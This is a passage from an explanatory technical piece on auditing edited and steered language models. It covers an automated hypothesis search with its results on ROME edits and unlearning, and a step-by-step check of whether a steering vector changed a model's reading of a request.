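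To test the method, Pope and colleagues gave one copy of a model each of 36 hidden personas in turn. In every run, at least one accepted hypothesis described the persona, even though all the groups of prompts were about other traits. They then applied the method to three real alterations. The table gives the average number of accepted hypotheses over three runs.

| Alteration | Statements about personality and values (135 groups) | Openings of encyclopedia-style sentences (50 groups) | Questions about common misconceptions (15 groups) |
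|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten ROME edits | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

Ten edits to Llama 3 8B were meant to change ten facts. According to one accepted hypothesis, the original model mostly described people as entertainers, while the edited model routinely recast them as political figures, often with links to the USSR or Albania. One edit involved Tirana, the capital of Albania, so Pope and colleagues suspect that the edits spilled over into unrelated text. A standard yes-or-no test of personality traits showed almost no change in the same model.

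The edited model may have mistaken an actor for a politician, which would be a changed reading of the subject. But the edits may also have made words about politics and Albania more likely whoever the subject was. Pope and colleagues didn't try to separate these explanations. One way to do so would be to ask the edited model about the same people's films or songs.

The search also can't be used to judge a single reply. The average accepted hypothesis for the edited model and the sentence openings ranked a random pair of replies correctly about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The search can miss rare failures, and it finds only changes that the chosen prompts bring out, as the zero in the last row shows. But it costs about nine cents per hypothesis, so a developer could afford to run it before release and use the accepted hypotheses to decide which misreadings to check for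 later.

### Checking one steered request

Suppose the developer's search suggested that a steering vector sometimes makes the model report sums instead of products. A user then submits the program in which f multiplies its inputs and asks for f(3, 4). The developer could check the reply as follows.

1. Run the prompt several times with steering and several times without it. If the answers agree, the developer may stop there, accepting that this misses cases such as f(2, 2).
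2. If they differ, change the input and ask the steered model for f(0, 9). When the reply is a choice between labels, reassign the labels instead.
3. In a separate conversation, ask the steered model which operation f performs, and compare its answer with the program.
4. Record the activations with and without steering at a layer after the vector. Ask an oracle trained on the original model whether the function is adding or multiplying, then repeat the question with the options reversed.
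5. If the results point to addition, withhold the steered answer. The developer can send the unsteered one or ask the user to confirm what they want.

| Check | Changed reading ("add") | Pushed answer ("7") |
|---|---|---|
| f(3, 4), with and without steering | 7 and 12 | 7 and 12 |
| f(0, 9), with steering | 9 | 7, or 0 if the push is too weak |
| Which operation does f perform? | Addition, unless the model copies the program | Multiplication, unless the model invents a reason for the 7 |
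| Oracle's answer, with steering | Adding, in both orders | Multiplying, in both orders |

The second step best distinguishes the two explanations because it depends on what the model computes rather than on how anyone describes the computation. It doesn't require the answer to the user's question, but someone has to write the new question, which is easy for a function with two inputs and much harder for a contract. Another model could write the questions, but it might misread the request too.

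Researchers have tested some of these steps together. Karvonen et al. and Blasi Núñez et al. combined paired runs with trained readers, but on fine-tuned models. Pope et al. combined paired runs with a blinded test, but over whole groups of prompts. Shih et al. changed the next move by replacing a state, but on a task with an exact rule. Nobody appears to have tested the full sequence on individual steered requests, so although the combination is reasonable, its rates of misses and false alarms are unknown. The restatement, the answer to f(0, 9) and the oracle's answer also all depend on activations that the same vector has altered, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent sources.
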